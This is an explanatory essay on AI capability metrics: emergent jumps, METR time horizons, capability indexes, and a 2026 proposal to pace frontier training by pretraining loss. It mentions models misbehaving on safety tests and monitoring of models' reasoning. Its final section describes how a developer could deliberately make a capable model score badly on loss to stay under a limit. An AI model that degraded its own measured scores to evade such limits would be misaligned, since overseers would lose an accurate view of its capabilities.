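where *C* is now the logarithm of computation, *H* is the amount of help and the *β*s are constants. Setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for the original questions. In the best-studied case, the help came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced each token of the answer. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as much. It scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. A forecast from the same small models without hints was 13 points too low.

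Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is good evidence that a flat line of zeros can contain a warning. The method also answers part of Wei's objection, because it never gives credit for a wrong answer. But the large models already existed when the researchers made their forecasts, and the method requires worked solutions or a stronger model. A developer trying to predict when its most advanced model will gain a new ability may have neither.

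### Sudden learning within a training run

The arguments from *p*ᴸ all assume that *p* rises smoothly, but some recent experiments have found that it doesn't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its examples. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40. At many model sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing.

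A chart with one model of each size can show a jump even when the chance of success rises gradually. Suppose successful models score 90% and failures score 5%, and the share of successes at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size might get 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size.

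To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token in the answer. The groups remained, so the difference between a model that had learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't was real, but the model size at which it appeared depended partly on chance.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models as they learned, using ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right next token stayed very small for much of a run, then jumped between two consecutive saved versions of the model. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes made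 it.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the improvement. This is strong evidence of a sudden change in the model itself. But the models were tiny by current standards and the main tests used a single prompt for each task, so the experiments don't show how many of the jumps reported in 2022 had the same cause.

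### Checking a jump or a smooth line

Two 2026 papers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* and *Small-Scale Experiments*, both conclude from the evidence so far that the choice of metric explains some irregular results but not all. Researchers who see a jump in exact match therefore have reason to rescore the same answers with a continuous metric, on enough questions to measure low scores, before attributing the jump to the model. If possible, they should also train several models of the same size.

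The second metric should separate the skills that a task combines. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset part of a small language model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Since guessing scores 25%, a model could make most of that jump just by learning to reply with one of the four letters. Counting valid replies separately would show how much of a jump came from learning the format and how much from knowledge.

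A smooth line needs the same scrutiny. Du and colleagues showed that the Brier score can improve while a model is still guessing. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that in machine translation, cross-entropy can keep falling while standard scores for translation quality get worse. An average can also hide sudden changes in its parts. If a model learns 1,000 equally weighted skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average score rises in steps of 0.1 points and looks smooth. A developer worried about one dangerous skill would have to test it separately.

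## Success rate, time horizon and the gap between models

A percentage score can hardly rise once a model gets nearly everything right. Developers then move to a harder benchmark, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR, the non-profit that asked maintainers to review AI-written code, tracks progress with time horizon, which has no ceiling. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The choice between success rate and time horizon can also change whether one developer seems to be catching up with another, because the gap between them can close on one metric while it widens on the other.

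### From human times to a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people with relevant skills. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gives three examples. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the numbers that represent words inside it) takes an engineer about eight hours. If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of 1 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 8.5.

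The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are constants that METR estimates for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The constant *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate *q* is

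*h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/*β*).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6.

A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

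Rein said METR chose task length over other kinds of difficulty because models could solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet often failed at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR wanted a measure that left out expertise and came closer to the number of actions a task requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this could hide real differences. Someone who knows calculus may solve a simple differential equation in the few minutes most people need to multiply 67 by 34, but the equation is harder in another sense. Rein accepted that the question was open.

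### From two hours to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon metric. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months.

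The direction is clear, but individual estimates are rough. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. Of those 228 tasks, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31. It estimated completion times for the rest, and its analysis suggests that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four.

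Changing the tasks can change the measured trend in time horizons. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered mostly the same models.

The fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter horizon. METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The curve assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope gentler, and the curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR found that other reasonable curves could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and double the 80% horizons.

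METR describes other limits that more data wouldn't remove. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times are new to each task, so a two-hour task takes a new hire or freelancer two hours and could take less for someone who knows the project. The November update added work that depends more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

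Companies' internal figures suggest that the limits matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. METR didn't measure the extrapolated horizons itself. Part of the gap may also come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which could make its horizon very short.

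### One improvement on two metrics

A simple model shows why success rates and time horizons can give such different impressions of progress. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the model has a probability *ε* of getting each step wrong, and any error ruins the task. If errors are independent, the chance of success is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, the same formula that explained sudden jumps in exact match. To find the longest task that the model completes with probability *q*, set this equal to *q* and take logarithms:

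*n* = log *q* / log(1 − *ε*) ≈ −log *q* / *ε*.

The approximation works because log(1 − *ε*) is close to −*ε* when *ε* is small. For a success rate of 50%, −log *q* is 0.693.

| Error per step | Success on a ten-step task | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 6,931 |

Each row has a tenth as many errors as the row above. The horizon grows tenfold each time, while the success rate rises by 8.6 percentage points and then by 0.9. Someone who saw only the success rates could conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

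The model is too simple to fit METR's data closely. It implies that the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, since −log 0.8 is 0.223 and −log 0.5 is 0.693. For Opus 4.6 that would be nearly four hours, but METR's curve gives just over one hour. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, as GPT-5's results showed, so an AI system can fail some short tasks every time and still succeed at many long ones.

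It also doesn't explain how horizons have grown so quickly. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate from a standard scaling law that halving the error takes about 90 times as much training computation. If each doubling of the horizon requires halving the error, three doublings in a year would take 90 × 90 × 90, or about 729,000, times as much. Most of the recent growth must therefore have come from something other than bigger training runs of the same kind.

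### Whether the gap between developers closes

Fogelson and colleagues ask what the choice of metric implies for competition between AI developers. They compare a company whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so the second company's models also improve, but more slowly. They combine spending, chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute, which grows each year by a factor of *a* for the company with the fixed budget and by a larger factor, *b*, for the other.

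Suppose two companies' models both start with an error rate of 10% per step, and the rate then falls tenfold every two years for the better-funded company and every four years for the other.

| Year | Ten-step success, fixed budget | Ten-step success, growing budget | 50% horizon, fixed budget | 50% horizon, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 72.5% | 90.4% | 22 | 69 |
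| 4 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 69 | 693 |
| 8 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 693 | 69,314 |

The gap in success rate widens to 18 points in year 2, then shrinks to 1 point by year 8. Over the same period, the gap in horizon keeps growing, from 47 steps to more than 68,000.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually closes on any bounded metric. If performance never falls as compute grows and can't pass some limit, both companies' scores must approach the same value. On an unbounded metric, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is effective compute. (The proof assumes that the metric's growth relative to log log *C* eventually settles into rising or falling steadily.)

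The double logarithm appears because taking the logarithm of exponential growth gives a straight line. After *t* years, the logarithms of the companies' compute are roughly *t* log *a* and *t* log *b*, so the difference between them keeps growing. Taking logarithms again gives log *t* + log log *a* and log *t* + log log *b*, which differ by log(log *b*/log *a*), whatever the value of *t*. A metric that grows like log log *C* therefore leaves a constant gap. Going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations raises log log *C* by only 0.69, so an unbounded metric has to grow extremely slowly for the gap to close.

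Chess gives an example of both outcomes. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each player a positive strength. A player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. (The logarithm of this strength is the kind of score used to rank chatbots.) Ignoring draws, a program with a strength of 100 beats a human champion with a strength of 1 about 99% of the time, and a program with a strength of 10,000 wins 99.99% of the time. The win rate against people cannot exceed 100%, and a cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion. But strength has no upper limit, and the stronger program wins about 99% of its games against the weaker one. The weaker program is therefore good enough for someone who only wants to beat people, but not for someone who has to beat the best program.

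The theorem holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although the gap then takes longer to close. The assumption that improvements spread between companies matters more. A company that keeps its best algorithms and data secret slows its rivals down, and if shared progress stopped, the argument would fail. Even a closing gap may not help a smaller company when only one company can win, since a government contract can go to the model that is better by a tenth of a point.

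### Opposite conclusions for policy

Fogelson and colleagues apply the result to export controls, which restrict a rival country's access to advanced chips. If the value of an ability keeps growing with performance on an unbounded metric, the controls can maintain a lead for as long as they last. The companies or governments that can pay for the most compute can also control who uses the strongest abilities. If performance above some level adds little value, controls only delay the rival, and the ability eventually spreads to many developers.

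Some dangers have a threshold of this kind. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. A regulator who supervises only the few largest developers would be unprepared when many smaller ones reach the same level. Other dangers keep growing as models improve, for example because an attacker can reach more targets. In cybersecurity, the outcome also depends on how much the same progress helps defenders.

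A bounded score can also hide a growing danger. Suppose the share of tests on which models misbehave halves every year, while the average harm from each case triples because the models have more power. The test results improve, but the expected harm rises by 50% a year.

These conclusions apply to the long run, and the theorem does not specify when they take effect. In the example above, a government that looked only two years ahead would see the gap widen on both metrics. A delay of several years could also be worthwhile if it gives people time to prepare defences.

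### Whether progress has sped up

A metric's scale also affects whether progress seems to accelerate. If horizons go from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, each gain in hours is larger than the last, but the gains in the logarithm are equal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line on its chart, and acceleration means the doubling time is getting shorter.

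Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested four metrics: the time horizon, its own general capability index, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the results of models released over the following six months. It then repeated the process with more of the data.

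Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't settle how fast future progress will be.

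WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could have missed a change. The other three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so they are weak evidence about work that is harder to mark.

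### A capability index and its units

Three of Epoch AI's four metrics were capability indexes. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that early and new models can be compared even when no single benchmark suits both. An early model may score near zero on every current benchmark, while a new one scores near 100% on every old benchmark. Models tested on both old and current benchmarks make it possible to place them all on the same scale.

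For the mathematics index, Epoch AI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. Because these values include each question's difficulty, a model that gets half of a hard test right generally receives a higher ability score than one that gets half of an easy test right.

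The fit doesn't determine the units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but 0 and 1 would fit equally well. Changing these two values doesn't affect whether progress looks steady, but a nonlinear change to the scale does. Replacing every ability *θ* with exp(*θ*), and rewriting the formula to match, would leave the ranking and every predicted answer the same but make steady progress look exponential, much as switching from cross-entropy to perplexity changes the gaps between models. Fogelson and colleagues note that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of the gaps to mean anything.

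This formula gives a 100% chance of success only at infinite ability, so anyone fitting it also has to decide how to treat a perfect score. Counting it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above a question with *a* equal to 1, while counting it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Epoch AI has since changed its general index to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the change gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the new version still depends on how perfect scores are treated.

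A single index also hides differences between abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking would mislead a company that wants a coding agent.

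### What a further gain is worth

Which of these scales is right depends on how people use the model, because that determines the value of an improvement. Fogelson and colleagues contrast an engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours with one who wants to hand over the longest possible task. Suppose both have a project of 100 steps. The first divides it into ten pieces, checks each one and has the agent redo any that fail, while the second checks nothing until the end.

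| Error per step | Average attempts at pieces, with checks | Chance that the unchecked project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 10.1 | 90% |

The better model saves the first engineer one attempt in eleven, which is worth little if attempts are easy to repeat. For the second engineer, it turns a project that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. The first engineer should compare models by their success rate on short tasks, and the second by their time horizon.

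The right success rate for the horizon depends on how much a failure loses compared with what a success gains. If a failure loses *L* times what a success gains, handing over the task is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above *L*/(1 + *L*), the same threshold as for answering a question in an exam that penalises wrong answers. The 50% horizon is therefore the relevant one when the loss equals the gain, and the 80% horizon when the loss is four times the gain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* similarly recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work an agent can do without review.

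No published horizon is adequate when failures are much more serious. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, while assuming a constant error rate per step gives about 10 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Some people prefer to measure reliability by counting "nines", which treats going from 90% to 99% as the same amount of progress as going from 99% to 99.9%. If the task and the harm from each failure stay the same, the first step prevents 90 failures per thousand attempts and the second prevents only 9. The two steps are equally valuable only if the number of attempts or the harm from each failure has grown tenfold between them, which can happen when people respond to a more reliable model by giving it more work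 or more dangerous work.

Users can also test whether a model is good enough for their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work and compared the results with the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

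## Pretraining loss as a measure of frontier progress

Pretraining loss is the cross-entropy per token, in natural logarithms, that a model reaches in pretraining. Measuring it requires only text that the model has not seen, whereas success rates, time horizons and capability indexes all depend on which tasks someone chose as a test. AI companies track pretraining loss closely but have rarely published it.

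On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss to set shared limits on how far they go. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a curve for Anthropic's models. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it for a limit. Much of the dispute arises because a low loss helps a company show progress but counts against it under a limit.

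### The case for loss

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely text takes fewer bits to store than surprising text. Pachocki argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training such a compressor on a huge amount of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence this training produces. If so, loss tracks many abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test.

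OpenAI calculates its loss on a fixed sample of its own code. The code isn't public, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, as they had memorised parts of SWE-bench. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, shows that the practice is older than the proposal. One of them calls the code the company's best held-out test and repeats a joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

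Loss also stays useful longer than most benchmarks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark, but it can still compare the loss of GPT-3.5 and its newest models on the same code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is struck by how closely loss still tracks models' apparent performance in practice.

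Pachocki matched levels of loss to what models could do. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the figures, and *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) gives a fuller account.

| Loss per token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
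| about 0.76 | solutions to one open mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68–0.70 | further abilities, which no current test could assess |

The last row is a forecast. Pachocki expects new abilities at that level but doesn't know which, and nobody had predicted the abilities in the earlier rows either. A limit at 0.70 would therefore restrain progress in general without ruling out any particular danger.

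Pachocki's main concern is that pretraining could advance faster than researchers learn to monitor the resulting models. AI systems already suggest ideas for pretraining algorithms, and he thinks a rapid series of advances could come as soon as 2027. He wants developers to agree on limits, defined by loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after safety research reaches a set milestone, such as a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

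A limit on computing power would be simpler to define than a limit on loss, but it would not restrain a company that trains more efficiently. If a company finds an algorithm that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation, a compute limit allows it to go much further, while a loss limit stops it at the same point. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far below outside estimates.

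### A fall seven times as fast

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which covered 13 models. They fitted two joined straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computation removes a fixed percentage of the loss above some floor, so successive falls in loss get smaller. If the loss starts 0.30 above the floor and each tenfold increase removes 20% of the remaining gap, the first three falls are 0.060, 0.048 and 0.038. If the fall in loss becomes steeper instead, something other than a steady increase in computation must explain it.

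The ratio of seven is rough. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. In the earlier period, loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within months of each other, and then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A trend line starting at GPT-4 would be nearly flat, so the later fall would look far more than seven times as steep.

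Some of that flatness may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.958 instead of 0.91, because the same total loss would be spread over fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of 0.054, although the chart shows only 0.006. The new tokenizer can't directly explain a break in 2026, but it could have hidden earlier progress and made the break look sharper.

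The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One possible cause is that recent models train on more code, so they improve faster on OpenAI's test than in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material for 19 models with downloadable weights. The choice of material made little difference to how loss related to capability. This supports using code as a test, although the training mixture may have changed more across OpenAI's models than across these.

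### Catching up after a stall

OpenAI may simply have fixed its pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), commenting on METR's analysis, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then did several larger training runs with computing power it already had. Gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on and faults METR for leaving it out.

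GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI had reached about 0.76 by November 2026. Over this longer period, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is about twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of the later one. If the research had reached OpenAI's models as it was done, the curve could have been close to a straight line.

Anthropic's curve suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation. According to Techkoll, METR later interpreted Anthropic's loss as also falling faster in 2026, though less clearly. Part of the contrast comes from earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI can explain that part, but not faster progress at Anthropic.

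The next year should help distinguish between the explanations. A company that is catching up should slow down once it has used up its backlog. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, the fall could continue or steepen.

### Three per cent or a trillionfold

GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 per token and GPT-4.5 about 0.876. The difference of 0.028 is small per token and lowers perplexity from 2.47 to 2.40, or about 3%. But it compounds with the length of a text, because the probability a model assigns to the whole text is the product of the probabilities for its tokens.

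| Length of text in tokens | GPT-4.5's probability for the text, as a multiple of GPT-4o's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 trillion |

The last figure is e²⁸, because an improvement of 0.028 per token adds up to 28 over 1,000 tokens. The 3% figure may understate the practical difference, but e²⁸ exaggerates it just as much. Both models give the exact program a negligible probability, about 1 in 10³⁹³ for GPT-4o and 1 in 10³⁸⁰ for GPT-4.5, and a user rarely needs one exact program. If the models were used for compression, GPT-4o would compress the program to 163 bytes and GPT-4.5 to 158.

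The same improvement in average loss can matter a lot or very little to users, depending on which tokens improve. GPT-4.5 could gain 28 units by making each of the 1,000 tokens 3% more likely, which would hardly affect its work. It could also gain them by raising the probability of just seven tokens from 1% to 55% each. If those tokens decided whether the program worked, GPT-4.5 could succeed where the other model almost always failed.

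The size of an improvement is also hard to judge because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Some choices in any text are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a variable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 16% of the total loss, but if no model could get below 0.60, it removes 48% of the removable loss. Pachocki acknowledges that small changes could matter more as models approach this floor. Equally spaced limits might then allow a much larger gain in ability at the last step than at the first.

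### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's strongest evidence comes from models that share almost the same loss. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Loss per token | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

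Pretraining loss can't include this improvement because developers measure it before reinforcement learning starts. It also tests a different skill, since a base model given "48 × 76 =" has to predict the answer at once, while a reasoning model can first write that 48 × 70 is 3,360 and 48 × 6 is 288, then add them to get 3,648. Pachocki himself says that this kind of reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

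The same table offers some support for Pachocki. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o without the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, so better pretraining did coincide with a more capable model. Kaplan accepts this and describes loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". An unusually low loss suggests that the finished model will be strong, but a model with an ordinary loss may turn out to be strong too.

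The bound still depends on what the developer does next. A base model with a low loss can be a poor assistant until further training teaches it to follow instructions. If a company does this training badly, the released model may have a low index score even though another company could make the same base model perform much better. That hidden potential matters for safety, especially if someone might steal the model.

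### An acceleration that the index doesn't show

If loss drives capability, a sudden change in how fast loss falls should also appear in the index. METR found no matching break in 2026, either in Epoch AI's index or in its own. A change of scale can't explain the discrepancy. Plotting perplexity instead of loss bends the two lines slightly, but one is still about seven times as steep as the other immediately on either side of the break. Any smooth index that depended on loss alone would also show the break.

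Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the index rose by 10 points as loss fell by 0.028. If the index always rose in that proportion, a decline in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier trend, which Ivanov cites, is 16.6 points a year. One pair of models is too little evidence to establish a ratio, but the gap is large enough to show that the index doesn't rise by a fixed amount for a given fall in loss.

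Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note on 5 December, according to Techkoll. Models may also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason or correct mistakes. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores when loss hardly changes, and slower progress in it could offset a faster fall in loss. Both indexes let models use many tokens, whereas loss measures one prediction at a time. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its formal reports.

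The timing fits the idea that the two metrics track different parts of development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, but at different times. Someone who followed only OpenAI's loss would have seen almost no improvement while its progress on the index sped up, then a sudden leap more than a year later.

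The cause of the 2024 acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, giving models more computation when they answered, and having them write out their reasoning. The index reflects the combined effect of these changes, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Why companies' figures don't compare

Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so comparing its losses with OpenAI's does not show which company is ahead. A loss of 0.8 on repetitive code may reflect a weaker model than a loss of 1.2 on difficult prose. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and even those can differ because of the text each company chose.

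Differences between tokenizers are one part of the problem, and they are easy to correct by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a program into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 900. Two models that give the whole program the same probability could have losses of 0.904 and 1.004 per token, but their losses per character would be equal. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind before comparing models from different developers.

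A common test would solve the remaining problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a reasonable third party could quite easily put together one dataset for testing every leading company's models. The third party would have to keep the text private so that models couldn't be trained on it. It would also need access to the base models, because the further training that turns them into chatbots changes the probabilities they assign to text.

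Shared limits may not need perfectly comparable figures at first. In Kaplan's summary of Pachocki's idea, each laboratory could use the measure on its own to help pace its work. A company could promise to stop at a certain level on its own scale, and an auditor could check that the scale stayed the same. But rivals would have to agree that their promises were equally demanding, which is difficult if nobody can compare the levels.

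### Making a good model score badly

A company can't lower its model's loss on unseen private code by having the model exaggerate its confidence, because cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule. The company has to improve the model's predictions or obtain the code.

A limit reverses the incentive by making a bad score desirable, and a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent someone from getting one deliberately. Ivanov uses the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives any text containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

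A much smaller distortion would be enough. Suppose a company modifies GPT-4.5 so that it assigns one token in every thousand a probability 1.4 trillion times lower than before. That adds 28 units to the loss on those tokens and 0.028 to the average. By this metric GPT-4.5 would look like GPT-4o, although 999 of every 1,000 predictions are as good as before. If the chosen token is a rare symbol with a common substitute, the model may remain almost as useful. The company could also restore the lost predictions later with a little training.

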